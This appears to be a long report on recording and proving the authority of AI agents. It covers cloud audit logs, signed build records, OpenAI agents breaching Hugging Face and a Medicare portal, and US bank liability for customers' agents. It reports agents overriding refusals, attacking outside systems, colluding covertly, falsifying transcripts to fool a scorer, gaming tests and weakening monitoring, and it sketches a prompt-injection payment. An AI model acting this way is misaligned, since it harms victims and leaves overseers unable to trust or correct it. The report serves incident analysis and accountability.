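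A company can require people to give a "source identity" when they take on a role, so that the original user stays visible even after switching to another role. The company arranges for its users or login system to supply the value. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* says that AWS does not control this value, which can be at most 64 characters long and cannot contain spaces. That is enough for a ticket number but too short for most instructions. CloudTrail also has a field for some actions that an outside company takes with temporary delegated access, but it contains only that company's account number.

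Agents on a developer's machine generally use the developer's credentials. In a sample log entry that AWS published, an agent's request to read a file is listed under the identity "DeveloperRole". A separate field shows that the request came through a server that AWS runs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. AWS can use the same information to enforce limits, so a company could forbid deletions that come through the MCP server while letting the engineer delete things by hand with the same role.

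This works only while the agent uses that server. AWS acknowledges that a coding agent can instead run the equivalent command in a terminal, which sends the request straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and without the marker. The log entry may then look the same as one for the engineer's own action. Even requests through the server appear in the log only if the customer has turned on an additional type of logging. A company that runs its own MCP server can label its agents' sessions, but its own software writes the label. In March 2026, AWS was still describing the automatic markers as recent, so they may not have existed when Cost Explorer failed.

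CloudTrail is a fairly neutral source for the payroll company, because AWS has little stake in whether somebody else's agent followed its instructions. In the Kiro case, AWS kept the log of its own engineer's actions.

### What signed build records prove

Before deployment, an automated service usually turns the source code into a package that computers can run. An attacker who gets into this build process can add harmful code that no reviewer sees. Attackers did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, which then put its own valid signature on the infected updates. Signed build records are meant to catch such tampering, and three projects are widely used for them.

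With in-toto, the software's owner signs a plan listing the steps, the keys that may sign each one, and the files each step should take in and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the hashes of the actual files. A checker can then confirm that the package came from the expected steps and that no files were swapped between them.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for trustworthy builds. Its build record, or provenance, links the hash of the finished package to the source version, the build settings and the service that built it. At the third build level, the service must keep its signing key away from developers' build instructions, so a developer, or an agent acting as one, can't easily forge the record.

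Sigstore saves developers from having to protect a secret signing key for years. A person or an automated job logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary signing key to that identity for about ten minutes. A public log records the signature.

Together these records can give strong evidence of which code went into a package, where that code came from and how the company built the package. They are much weaker evidence of whether an agent had permission to deploy it, because deployment happens after the build and the same package can go to the test system or the live one. If the agent used the engineer's login, the Sigstore certificate will also contain the engineer's identity.

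An in-toto plan comes closest to an authority record because it is a signed list of who may do what. It could include deployment as a step and restrict that step to certain keys. But it normally covers every release of the software, whereas the engineer's restriction applied to one task for about a day. SLSA has a similar limit. The highest level of its newer part on source code requires a second trusted person to review each change. That review is evidence that somebody accepted the code, which is different from permission to deploy it to the live system on a particular day.

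### A forbidden deployment with valid signatures

Suppose the payroll company uses all three. The agent fixes the rounding error and commits the change with the engineer's key. A colleague reviews the code, finds it correct and approves it. The tests pass, and the build service produces a package with SLSA provenance and a Sigstore signature. At 16:10 on Thursday, the agent uses the engineer's role to install the package on the live system.

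On Friday, the pay run uses the new rounding, and the payslips no longer match the totals that the finance team approved on Wednesday. The deployment was forbidden, but the only evidence of that is a sentence in the agent's conversation with the engineer. An investigator finds that the commit signature, approval, provenance and certificate are all valid, and that the hash of the package on the live system matches the one in the build record. The in-toto plan permits the engineer's key to deploy, the engineer's role allows changes to the live system, and the code is correct.

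A narrower role would have prevented this, but the company would have had to restore the permission the following week so the engineer could update the live system. A deployment freeze is simpler. Some deployment systems can block changes for a set period or require a named person to approve each one, but nobody had turned the engineer's sentence into such a rule.

The payroll company could also adapt its existing tools. The in-toto format allows new kinds of statement, so a manager could sign one allowing the package with a given hash to run on the test system now and on the live system after 18:00 on Friday. The deployment system would have to refuse any package without a suitable statement, and the manager's key would need to be inaccessible to the agent.

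Peer review like AWS's has a similar advantage, because the approval comes from someone other than the engineer whose credentials the agent is using. A reviewer who saw a plan to delete the Cost Explorer environment would have had a good chance of stopping it. The payroll mistake is harder to catch this way, because the colleague who reviewed the change was right about the code but would have needed to see the engineer's original instruction to know that the change had to wait until after the pay run.

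## Agents that entered other organisations' systems: Hugging Face and Medicare, 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered the systems of two organisations without permission. These were Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Unlike in the Amazon case, where outsiders could not find out what the engineer had permitted, nobody claims that these agents had permission, and OpenAI describes both intrusions as unintended. The victims needed to know whose agents had been in their systems, and OpenAI held most of the evidence. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days but could not name the attacker. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it, nearly 12 weeks after the intrusion.

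### One attack and two investigations

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running the test, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to the public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions clearly required each agent to attack an assigned program through one specified weakness, and that an agent would fail if it used any other route. Those instructions are a reasonable record of what the agents were authorised to do, which plainly did not include attacking Hugging Face.

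Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. The company removed them and, on 16 July, announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and conclude that the attacker was a system of autonomous AI agents, but it still did not know which model the agents used.

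OpenAI did not at first connect the announcement with its own agents. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face at that point. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

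The matching credentials were hard to explain unless both companies were investigating the same incident, whereas a server name in a log could have several explanations. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) made the connection public on 21 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI discovered its own responsibility while asking for help with a clean-up that Hugging Face had already done.

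OpenAI could have found out much earlier, because some of its employees had already read part of the evidence. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching parts of the internet it was not allowed to use. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and to the message board the agents had improvised, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second investigation in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside reviewers did not check that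 claim.

### What the outside reviewers received

On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs. METR evaluates what AI models can do, and Redwood works on AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

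The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they value at about $400,000. They worked mainly from a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, which included the models' reasoning text. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for anything else they wanted, and OpenAI supplied more data several times.

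OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were found to have gone to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, although OpenAI was not using one that read transcripts.

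The review is narrow, and OpenAI set most of its limits. It covers 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data come from 7 July or later. It leaves out the messages that agents exchanged in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The reviewers state at the start that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

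In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified at least one tool call, showing a command or result that was not the real one. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". These agents did this unprompted, whereas Dai and colleagues had to make a harness falsify its log for their experiment. Every falsification the reviewers found was a small, obvious test, but they point out that a more careful one would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them.

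Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The reviewers say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

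Hugging Face ended up in a better position, partly by accident, because it analysed its log with a model that had no connection to the attacker. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked material that contained real attack commands. It therefore ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, before it knew who had attacked it.

### Independent readers of OpenAI's records

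The outside reviewers were independent, but they relied on records controlled by OpenAI, the company with the most to lose. OpenAI's systems produced both the messages and the transcripts, and OpenAI decided which of them to hand over, so the review did not make the records neutral.

They did make it harder for OpenAI to withhold transcripts unnoticed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of a few hundred active agents, many messages would have had no matching action in the transcripts. To hide the gap, OpenAI would have had to remove those messages too, along with other agents' replies to them. The check is good, but both the messages and the transcripts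 came from OpenAI.

The choice of records also affected the findings. For the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. They write that the return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it would presumably have been less accurate, even though it would have been equally independent.

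The strongest evidence comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had kept its own log and replaced the credentials before it knew who the attacker was, so OpenAI could not have shaped that evidence. OpenAI's admission was also against its own interest. Together, these facts leave very little doubt that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. Findings about the number of participants and their motives depend much more on OpenAI's data, and the evidence for what its staff knew in May and June is mostly OpenAI's own statements.

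On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the terms and asks for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. METR also wants a fuller inquiry, which would trace the behaviour to the model's training and judge whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first review can establish basic facts sooner. That seems a fair defence of the August review, provided that a fuller inquiry follows.

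A developer's own agents may be able to change the monitoring that its records depend on. In October, OpenAI confirmed that two of its agents had done this and that one of them had wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Many agents and no single log

The attack on Hugging Face was spread over hundreds of logs, so an investigator could not follow it by reading one log from beginning to end, as is possible when a single agent causes a loss. One agent found credentials and posted them on the message board. Others used them, and some of those posted what they had taken. At least one agent then read data from Hugging Face's live systems without connecting to them, because another agent had already put the files somewhere public. Its own transcript would show little more than a download. When an agent used a Hugging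 Face customer's credentials, Hugging Face's log could show that customer's account, although the customer had done nothing.

OpenAI had made attribution harder by giving many agents the same credential for the internal service where they first left messages. The credential in a log entry therefore did not show which agent had used it. OpenAI stopped issuing the credential to new runs on 5 and 6 July. On the board that the agents built afterwards, each agent chose its own name and nothing verified its identity. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action.

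Some agents responded with a partial remedy of their own, adding digital signatures to important messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and 429 messages carried signatures. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had claimed that name and key. It did not connect the name to a particular run at OpenAI or to anything OpenAI had permitted. One agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

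The messages mattered as much as the credentials because many of them assigned work. An agent calling itself PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The reviewers sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. That agent was authorised only to pass a test, whereas in a properly authorised chain each assignment would lead back to a person entitled to give it.

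An agent further down the chain might have had no way to tell whether an instruction was authorised. OpenAI had trained the research model to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, and one of its researchers suggested that this could explain why agents accepted the assignments. A log showing that an agent received an instruction and carried it out would look normal unless it also recorded who had issued the instruction and under what authority.

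It is also hard to say which agent was responsible. One agent started the search for Hugging Face credentials, a second found them, and a third became an important coordinator once the attack was under way. PHASEONE[big], the most prominent organiser on the board, joined late and lost interest when the attack produced nothing it could use. This makes little practical difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran all the agents. OpenAI also held all the transcripts, so it could piece together everything that happened.

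Neither would be true if the agents had belonged to several companies. In the case of the unwanted business-class ticket, for example, the provider of the user's agent, the booking agency and the airline would each hold part of the conversation and have a reason to blame the other two. Signed receipts from each receiving service would help establish who had asked for what, but would not show that the requests had been authorised.

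### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs a website where researchers can look up aggregated Medicare statistics. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines went there for data. The task concerned medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's Portuguese report, *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got into files that were not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

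OpenAI could authorise the research, but only Services Australia could authorise access to its files. Even a complete record of OpenAI's instructions would therefore not have shown whether that access was authorised. The portal's refusals are the closest thing to a statement of what its owner allowed, and they would be useful evidence if the portal logged them.

The government did not detect the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would examine why. OpenAI found it only in August, after the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of its agents' past behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes a search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach "might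 not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Australia therefore relies heavily on OpenAI for the details. In its first notice, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But Dinheiro Vivo's report of the October hearing lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. OpenAI may have learned more since its first notice, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

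The list of affected websites also grew. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data from at least five federal and state sites, some of it not public. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, is helping with a forensic investigation, which could produce a second account of what happened at Medicare if the old portal kept usable logs.

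### From access to notice

OpenAI's notice of the breach reached Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, eastern Australian time, just under 83 days after the agent entered the portal early on 19 June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84 days, but that figure counts from 18 June to 10 September and so mixes two time zones.

The delay had two parts, before and after OpenAI found out, which TechRadar dates to 11 August. If that date is right, OpenAI held the evidence for about 53 days without knowing what was in it, then knew for about 30 days without telling the agency. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but OpenAI would have to decide to tell the agency sooner to shorten the second.

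Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He added that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." OpenAI now intends to notify those affected even when it has only partial information.

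Australia caused some of the delay after that. OpenAI had written to an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia also has a poor record of reporting data breaches. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that in 117 of 165 cases, the agency took 50 or more days to inform the privacy regulator after it knew. OpenAI's 30-day delay was shorter, but it was a delay in telling a victim who didn't know that anything had happened, rather than a regulator.

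| Incident | Access | OpenAI connected it to its agents | Notice to the victim | Access to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days, though Hugging Face had already detected the attack |
| Medicare portal | Early on 19 June, Australian time | 11 August | 10 September, Australian time | Just under 83 days |
| New South Wales government | About a week before the 6 October hearing | Not stated | Within 48 hours, according to Kwon | About 2 days |

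The third case is the most encouraging, because Kwon attributes the speed to a new system that monitors training runs as they happen. The 48-hour figure comes only from OpenAI, and it isn't clear whether the period began with the access or with the alarm.

Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems, but they don't give the dates needed for a comparison. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic searched its own records using its own methods.

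Victims can also lose evidence when they are notified late. Many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few weeks or months. A victim that learns of an intrusion after almost 12 weeks may no longer have its own record, which leaves only the one kept by the company that caused the intrusion. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in October. Some of those organisations may no longer be able to check what they were told.

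### Whether this points to catastrophic harm

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the three reviewers wrote in a personal capacity, calls the incident "a major warning shot". There are good reasons to take that seriously. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's live systems. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to collect information for the others. The people in charge had meant to keep the agents apart, and did not understand what the agents were doing until after a victim published an account of it.

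The agents did little harm compared with the access they gained. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The Medicare portal held aggregated statistics, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to an earlier Fortune article (2026).

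The agents also did not behave much like a group determined to keep control. The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many of the runs stopped at once, probably for an unrelated reason. After Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, one of them took the refusals as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. When the reviewers saw agents plan to falsify transcripts, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer they imagined, not people, and they showed little interest in altering their own reasoning text. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products, which were off during the test, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

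The absence of malice is only limited reassurance, because agents can do serious harm without it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database, apparently without any wish to do harm. If OpenAI's agents had concluded that the clues they wanted were in a hospital's systems, their motive would have been just as trivial, but the consequences might have been much worse. The two cases are fairly strong evidence that a developer can lose track of a large number of capable agents, but weaker evidence that such agents would go on to cause a catastrophe. METR had earlier listed the question of whether the agents would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances, but it was not among the seven questions that the reviewers agreed on with OpenAI.

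## Customers' AI agents in US bank accounts, and who bears a loss

In October 2026, several large US banks announced limits on AI agents that log in to customers' accounts, usually with passwords the customers have shared. These agents, unlike OpenAI's agents in the Medicare portal, had the account holders' permission to enter, but it was unclear what they were allowed to do once inside.

### What the banks noticed

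Axios published the main report in late October. It relied on people familiar with the matter, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said many customers had given an agent their username or password, against their bank's terms. Axios had also found signs of agents acting without customers' authorisation, such as phoning a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. Mills added that the agents were largely following instructions and were not emptying accounts.

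One senior bank official told Axios, according to Mother Jones, that banks struggle to tell different agents apart, or to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or it had gone astray. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and "no separate audit trail", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. If the customer, an agent with her permission and an agent that has exceeded it each transfer $2,000, the bank's log could contain the same entry three times.

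Banks can detect some agents. Rick Wurster, the chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said that his company blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week when they try to move clients' money. That figure leaves out any agents Schwab mistook for people.

### How strong the evidence is

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House's AI czar, replied on X that most of the activity Axios described came from customers sharing credentials so that agents could act for them. This might break a bank's terms, he wrote, but "these are in no way cyberattacks". He is probably right about most of the activity, since Mills says much the same. But his distinction between user-authorised agents and rogue ones leaves out an agent that logs in with the customer's consent and then makes a payment she had forbidden.

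The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is thin. The officials who described it were anonymous, and TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that the reports do not establish any financial losses. A bank doesn't normally see what a customer asked an agent to do, so its staff would have to infer from odd behaviour or a later complaint that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Actualno's *Водещи банки в САЩ засичат AI агенти* reports that Morgan Stanley told CBS News it had seen no unauthorised agents on its platforms, although Axios's sources said it had begun blocking them. Both statements could be true if the blocking was a precaution.

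The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could automatically move idle money from a checking account, which pays about 0.1% on average, to an account paying 3.3% or more. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The security concerns may still be genuine, but the prospect of losing deposits gives banks an extra reason to emphasise agents' failures.

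### Blocks and liability warnings

The banks limited what agents could do and warned customers that they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes. The table draws on Hunton, The Paypers and the published terms of Citi and Wells Fargo.

| Bank | Access for outside agents | Who bears a loss, according to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logins with a customer's credentials; read-only data through services such as Plaid | A customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
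| Citi | No logins or transactions; limited read-only data | The customer, even if the agent ignored instructions, subject to applicable law |
| Bank of America | Limited, with a person approving money that leaves an account | Still to be worked out |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed, though the bank may block it | The bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own |

The sources disagree about when Chase's new terms take effect. Hunton gives 1 January 2027, but More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that they took effect on 27 October. More also quotes Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, telling customers who use outside agents to understand that "there's a liability transfer".

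Citi's terms are the most explicit. In an online user agreement updated in November, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives an agent her credentials, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised. Citi accepts no obligation to investigate, even if the agent's actions "conflict with any prompts or other instructions" the customer gave. It also holds her responsible for acts that exceed the authority she granted, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Under the contract alone, even a perfect record of her instructions would therefore not change her liability.

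Other banks followed in November. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citizens and PNC adopted similar terms. It also describes Citi's customers as fully at fault, which overlooks the exception for applicable law. Ally Bank warned customers by email that agents could misunderstand instructions and cause large losses. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) mentions that email and notes that such warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection.

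Wells Fargo already had a better way for customers to share access with other people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) lets a customer appoint a delegate, who has a separate username and, if the customer chooses, permission only to view the account. The bank then has a record of the permission and can tell the delegate's actions from the customer's. An agent with its own login would leave a similar record. This would not necessarily protect the customer from loss, because the agreement treats a delegate's unwanted transactions as authorised unless the law prohibits it.

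### An unwanted $2,000 payment

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to collect quotes for a roof repair and tells it not to pay anyone. The agent pays a roofer a $2,000 deposit, and the roofer refuses to return it. Whether she can recover the money from her bank depends heavily on how the agent paid. The last row of the table assumes that she runs a small company and that the agent used the company's account.

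| Payment | Test of authorisation | Who is out of pocket first | Record most likely to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from her personal account | Actual authority, and whether she gave the agent her credentials | The homeowner | Notice to the bank, before the payment, that the agent may no longer pay |
| Her personal credit card | Actual, implied or apparent authority | The card issuer, while she disputes the charge | A limit that the roofer saw before taking the card |
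| Wire from her company | Authority, or a security procedure that the bank followed | The company | A written restriction that the bank received before the wire |

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, govern the personal transfer. Section 1005.2(m) of the regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer furnished an "access device" (a card, code or other means of entering the account), unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when such a person, for example a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority the consumer gave.

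The homeowner told the agent not to pay anyone, but that probably won't help her against the bank because she gave the agent her password. The $2,000 has already left her account. If she reports the payment as unauthorised, section 1005.11 requires the bank to investigate, usually within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally credits the money. If the exclusion did not apply, section 1005.6 would generally limit her loss to $50 if she reported it promptly, and the Act would require the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised.

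A record of how the agent got the password could help her more than a record of the task. If the agent found the password in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, she had not furnished it. If she supplied the password only so that the agent could check her balance, she could also argue that the exclusion does not apply. The exclusion mentions only furnishing the device, but the person in the commentary's example also had authority to make transfers. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for retail banks, does not rely on that distinction and warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

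The credit card protects her better. Section 1026.12(b) of Regulation Z limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Under section 1026.13, she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer may recover the money from the roofer, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes.

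The customer's instruction to pay nobody is good evidence that the agent had no actual authority, but apparent authority depends on what the roofer could reasonably conclude from her conduct. An agent that arrives with her name, address and card details looks authorised. If it had also shown the roofer a signed limit of "quotes only", he could hardly have thought it was allowed to pay. The same instruction in the agent provider's private file, which he would not have seen, would help her much less. If the roofer never did the work, she could also dispute the charge on that ground, without any evidence about the agent.

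Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, covers the company's wire. A bank and a business customer usually agree on a security procedure, such as a password followed by a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, section 4A-202(b) binds the company to the payment "whether or not authorized". Under section 4A-203, the company isn't bound if it can prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got the necessary information from a source it controlled. This would be very hard to prove, because the homeowner's company gave the agent its credentials.

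The record that could protect the company from the loss is a written restriction sent to the bank in time, such as "no wires to new payees without a phone call to the owner". The bank loses the protection of section 4A-202(b) if it ignores such an instruction, unless the instruction conflicts with a written agreement. That exception could matter at Citi, whose online agreement takes precedence over a board resolution that gives an employee less authority. Citi's separate terms for wire transfers also treat a request made after a successful login as "duly authorized", whoever is using the account. A company that wants a limit to bind Citi should therefore get Citi to accept it as part of the security procedure.

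### Whether an agent is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is not a person and nobody else initiated the transfer, the definition does not protect the homeowner. The exclusion for "a person" to whom she furnished her password would not cover the agent either, but this does not help her because the payment already falls outside the definition.

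A court might instead treat the agent as the customer's tool and find that she initiated the transfer herself, much as if she had set up an automatic bill payment badly. Or it might find that the company running the agent initiated the transfer. That company clearly counts as a person, but she furnished her password to it, so the exclusion would probably apply. Her best argument is that the company never had authority to pay and that the exclusion should not cover a password she shared for another purpose.

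The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts that an "electronic agent" helps to form if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This partly supports treating an agent as a tool, but it leaves open when an unwanted payment is attributable to the customer.

Lawyers disagree about which side this uncertainty favours. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the Act, while the Consumer Bankers Association worries that customers will go unprotected. According to Hunton, regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification. Under the text of Regulation E, the bank seems to have the better argument when the customer willingly gave the agent a password it could use to move money.

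### When someone deceives the agent

If a fraudster was involved, the result may change depending on whom the fraudster deceived. Suppose a fake agent tricks the homeowner into giving it her password and then takes $2,000. Under Regulation E's commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer by fraud, so she should be protected.

Now suppose her real agent visits a roofer's website containing hidden text that tells it to send a deposit to a fraudster. This is a prompt injection, text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The payment came from an agent she had willingly given her password, and the fraudster never had it. A court might compare this with a scammer tricking a person into sending money, where Regulation E often gives no protection. The Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that fraud in person-to-person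 payments has already exposed gaps in the Act.

A thief might also steal the password from the agent provider's servers. The homeowner gave it only to the provider, so she has a good argument that the thief's transfer was unauthorised. But Citi's terms treat anything done with shared or leaked credentials as authorised if she had given them to an outside agent.

All three payments could look alike in the bank's log. The agent's log could show whether it made the payment and which text led to it, and the provider's security records might show the theft. These details could decide whether the homeowner gets her $2,000 back. But the provider keeps both sets of records, and it may have a stake in the outcome if its weak security or a badly protected agent caused the loss.

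### What a bank's terms can change

Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Under the commentary to Regulation E, no agreement can impose more liability for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows, and a consumer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, does not raise the limit. Citi's clause on leaked credentials therefore looks the weakest. If a court found the thief's transfer unauthorised, it would have little reason to enforce a contract that treats the transfer as authorised.

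The clause rejecting any obligation to investigate is also doubtful when applied to consumers. A bank cannot avoid the investigation that section 1005.11 requires by stating in advance that the customer authorised everything. Citi says its records are conclusive about what someone did with a customer's credentials unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary. But the Act makes the bank prove authorisation, and a record of a correct password does not show who had permission to use it.

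The terms matter less when a customer knowingly gives an agent the power to pay and the agent overspends. Regulation E probably leaves the customer with that loss anyway, so the terms mostly just make this clearer.

Businesses have less protection. Section 4A-202(f) limits how far a bank can change the rules on unauthorised wires by contract, and a court decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable, whatever the customer has agreed. But the contract determines which procedure applies. A company that agrees to a password and a code, without asking for limits on payees or amounts, may have accepted most of the risk that its agent will misuse those credentials.

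### Card networks and American Express

The card networks offer more protection than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the major networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions. They also offer chargebacks, which return disputed payments to cardholders, and fund these protections with the fees merchants pay. These protections don't necessarily settle a dispute about an agent, because the issuer may still argue that the payment was authorised.

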